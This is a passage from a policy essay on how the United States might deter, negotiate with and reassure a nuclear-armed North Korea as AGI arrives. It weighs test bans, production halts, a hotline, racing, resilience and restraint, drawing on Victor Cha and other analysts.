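AGI could also make physical controls matter more, because the faster research goes, the larger the share of a programme's time that depends on materials and machines, which governments can still control. For example, if a 10-year programme includes 6 years of physical work, sanctions that slow that work by a fifth add 1.2 years, or 12 per cent. If AGI speeds up the research enough to cut the programme to 6.4 years, the same delay lengthens it by about 19 per cent.

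### Disarmament or limits

Successive American presidents have tried to get North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. After the 1994 deal collapsed, North Korea promised in 2005 to end its nuclear programmes and later destroyed a cooling tower at Yongbyon, but it never fully declared what it had. In 2012 it agreed to stop nuclear and missile tests in return for food, then launched a satellite within weeks. Cha concludes that the Kims never intended to disarm. When he was negotiating in 2006, a North Korean told him that the United States had attacked Afghanistan and Iraq because neither country had nuclear weapons.

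Cha proposes a "cold peace" instead. The United States would keep disarmament as a distant goal and negotiate now over limits on nuclear tests and missile production, a ban on passing nuclear weapons or technology to others, and ways to manage a crisis. It would repeat an earlier promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and encourage South Korea to tone down its plans to kill the North's leaders. It would also strengthen its alliances and keep threatening to destroy Kim's government if he used a nuclear weapon.

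| Aim | What it would achieve | How outsiders would check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete disarmament | Removes the weapons | Inspectors with access to the whole country | Kim refuses |
| Halt in production of weapons material | Stops the arsenal growing | Inspectors at every plant | Some plants may be secret |
| Ban on nuclear and long-range missile tests | Leaves new designs unproven | Seismometers, radars and satellites | Kim gives up useful data |
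| Hotline | Helps correct false alarms | Test calls | North Korea may not answer |

A halt in production would have the largest effect on the size of the arsenal. At 15 to 20 new warheads a year, North Korea's arsenal would grow from about 60 to between 135 and 160 in five years. But inspectors can only monitor the plants they know about. In an interview summarised in *Victor Cha* (Seo, 2026), Cha says the United States does not know where all of North Korea's nuclear facilities are.

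A test ban would be much easier to verify, because other countries can detect a nuclear explosion or a long missile flight without sending anyone to North Korea. The ban would also limit what Kim could gain from AGI, since his engineers could not check its simulations against new tests.

Negotiators would find it much harder to limit North Korea's AI directly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon, argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. Inspectors could struggle to tell whether a few hundred chips in an ordinary building were being used to run a factory or design a missile.

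A hotline is the most modest proposal and probably the cheapest. 38 North (2025) notes that the United States has no direct military channel to North Korea, only an indirect one through the UN Command in South Korea. North Korean officers rarely answer the border telephone, according to Cha, and American diplomats have slid letters under the door of North Korea's UN office in New York, but most came back unopened. A better line would help only if Kim wanted to use it. Each side would also need a secure way to prove its identity, because AI can now imitate a voice.

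Cha supports talks partly because researchers at his think tank, CSIS, found that North Korea launches fewer missiles and conducts fewer nuclear tests during periods of dialogue. This doesn't prove that talks cause the restraint, because North Korea may reduce its testing when it has already decided to talk.

### Would Kim negotiate?

Kim told his parliament in March 2026 that North Korea's nuclear status was "absolutely irreversible". In June, Park quoted a South Korean researcher who thought the North was seeking Chinese support for its nuclear build-up (*North Korea plays US-China rivalry card to justify 'irreversible' nuclear status*, 2026). Euronews reports that Kim demanded a larger arsenal in November after ignoring an overture from Trump (*North Korea's Kim calls for more warheads in tour of nuclear plants*, 2026).

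These statements rule out disarmament, but not necessarily a deal that lets Kim keep his existing weapons. In September 2025 he said he would have no reason to refuse talks if the United States dropped its "hollow obsession with denuclearization". According to Brookings, American strategy documents published in 2026 leave that word out. But the White House said in May that Trump and President Xi Jinping shared the goal of denuclearising North Korea. China's foreign ministry described China's position quite differently, as Moon (2026) notes in *From Complete Denuclearization of North Korea to Managing Nuclear Risk*.

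Trump hinted again on 4 December that he might meet Kim, who had recently met Xi (The Korea Herald, *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting N. Korean leader*, 2026). The same day, South Korea's ambassador in Washington said talks were still possible, although North Korea had not responded to American approaches (Park, *Kim-Trump talks remain possible, top envoy to US says*, 2026). Cha thinks Trump may want a deal to end the Korean War formally, but calls it "a very open question" whether this would lead to disarmament (O'Connor, *Why Trump should still talk to North Korea*, 2026).

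Kim needs a deal less than he did when he last met Trump in 2019, because Russia and China now give him much of what he wanted from sanctions relief. Cha thinks Kim mainly wants fewer American troops in South Korea. The United States bombed Iran two days after a round of talks, so Kim has reason to doubt that negotiating would protect him. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, says the attack has made a settlement harder, but it still urges South Korea to resume dialogue.

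Critics say negotiating limits would amount to accepting North Korea as a nuclear power, which might encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons and wait for the world to accept them. South Korea and Japan might also fear a deal that limited the missiles able to reach America but not those aimed at them. Cha replies that limits do not require formal recognition and that having almost no way to communicate is more dangerous. His case would be stronger if the deal also covered shorter-range missiles, though that would be harder to negotiate.

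### A long lead, resilience or restraint

Beyond these measures against North Korea, the United States needs a broader policy for the years when AGI arrives. Aschenbrenner wants it to keep a long lead in AI. Others want it to become better at surviving attacks, or to reassure countries that fear what it might do with AGI. Most of these proposals concern China, so they may work differently against a small country that has copied an AI model.

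Supporters of a race to AGI usually argue that AGI could arrive soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, and that somebody else will build it if the United States does not. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) model this view as a game between two countries, each of which does better by racing, whatever the other does. They argue that racing adds dangers the game leaves out, including nuclear instability and preventive war, and that cooperation could remove much of the reason to race.

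North Korea is not a player in that game because it would not be trying to build AGI first. It would benefit if others built AGI sooner and left it easy to copy. A long lead would still give the United States and its allies time to improve defences, search for smuggled chips and learn how AGI changes war, but racing could use up some of that time. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Kreps collection, argues that competition makes AI companies neglect safety and security. A company in a hurry may be easier to steal from, and faster American progress does not help if the best open-weight models keep up. Chip controls and better protection for model weights would do more than racing to keep North Korea behind.

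In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AGI race or slow it. Mazarr recommends a similar approach because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, through many small advances in different fields. If so, no country would gain complete control at a single moment, and governments would have time to respond to particular dangers. He would extend the effort to power grids, computer networks and disaster services.

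Resilience suits the uncertainty about whether Kim has AGI, because a power grid that can withstand a cyberattack is useful either way. It also gives him no new reason to fear a first strike. Shelters, spare hospitals and backup communications could save many lives after a nuclear attack, but no practical programme could keep such an attack on Seoul from being a catastrophe. Resilience could reduce the damage from Kim's other weapons, but deterrence would still be needed against his nuclear ones.

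*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States try to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Promises alone are unconvincing because an aggressive government would make them too. It would also accept a fixed loss to look peaceful, because it would gain even more than a peaceful government from not being attacked before its AI was ready. A signal therefore works better if the country loses something only when it breaks its promise. For example, it could place assets under outside control and lose them if it attacked.

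Even then, AGI might make the gains from attacking larger than any penalty, and a government that sincerely promises restraint today might change its mind or lose an election. Patell and Guest suggest combining measures such as regular diplomacy, rules inside government, and AI systems trained to respect other countries' sovereignty. They accept that none would be fully convincing if American dominance were certain. They think reassurance becomes easier when rivals doubt that AI could give the United States such dominance or that the United States would use it against them.

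Against North Korea, the first problem may be smaller than against a country without nuclear weapons, since Kim's arsenal already makes an attack dangerous for the attacker. The second is harder. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after a change of president and later went to war with Iran, so Kim is unlikely to trust a promise meant to last for decades. A more limited promise could still help, because in a crisis he only has to believe that an attack is too unlikely at that moment to justify firing first. Toning down talk of killing North Korea's leaders, giving advance notice of military exercises and maintaining a working hotline could all help persuade him.
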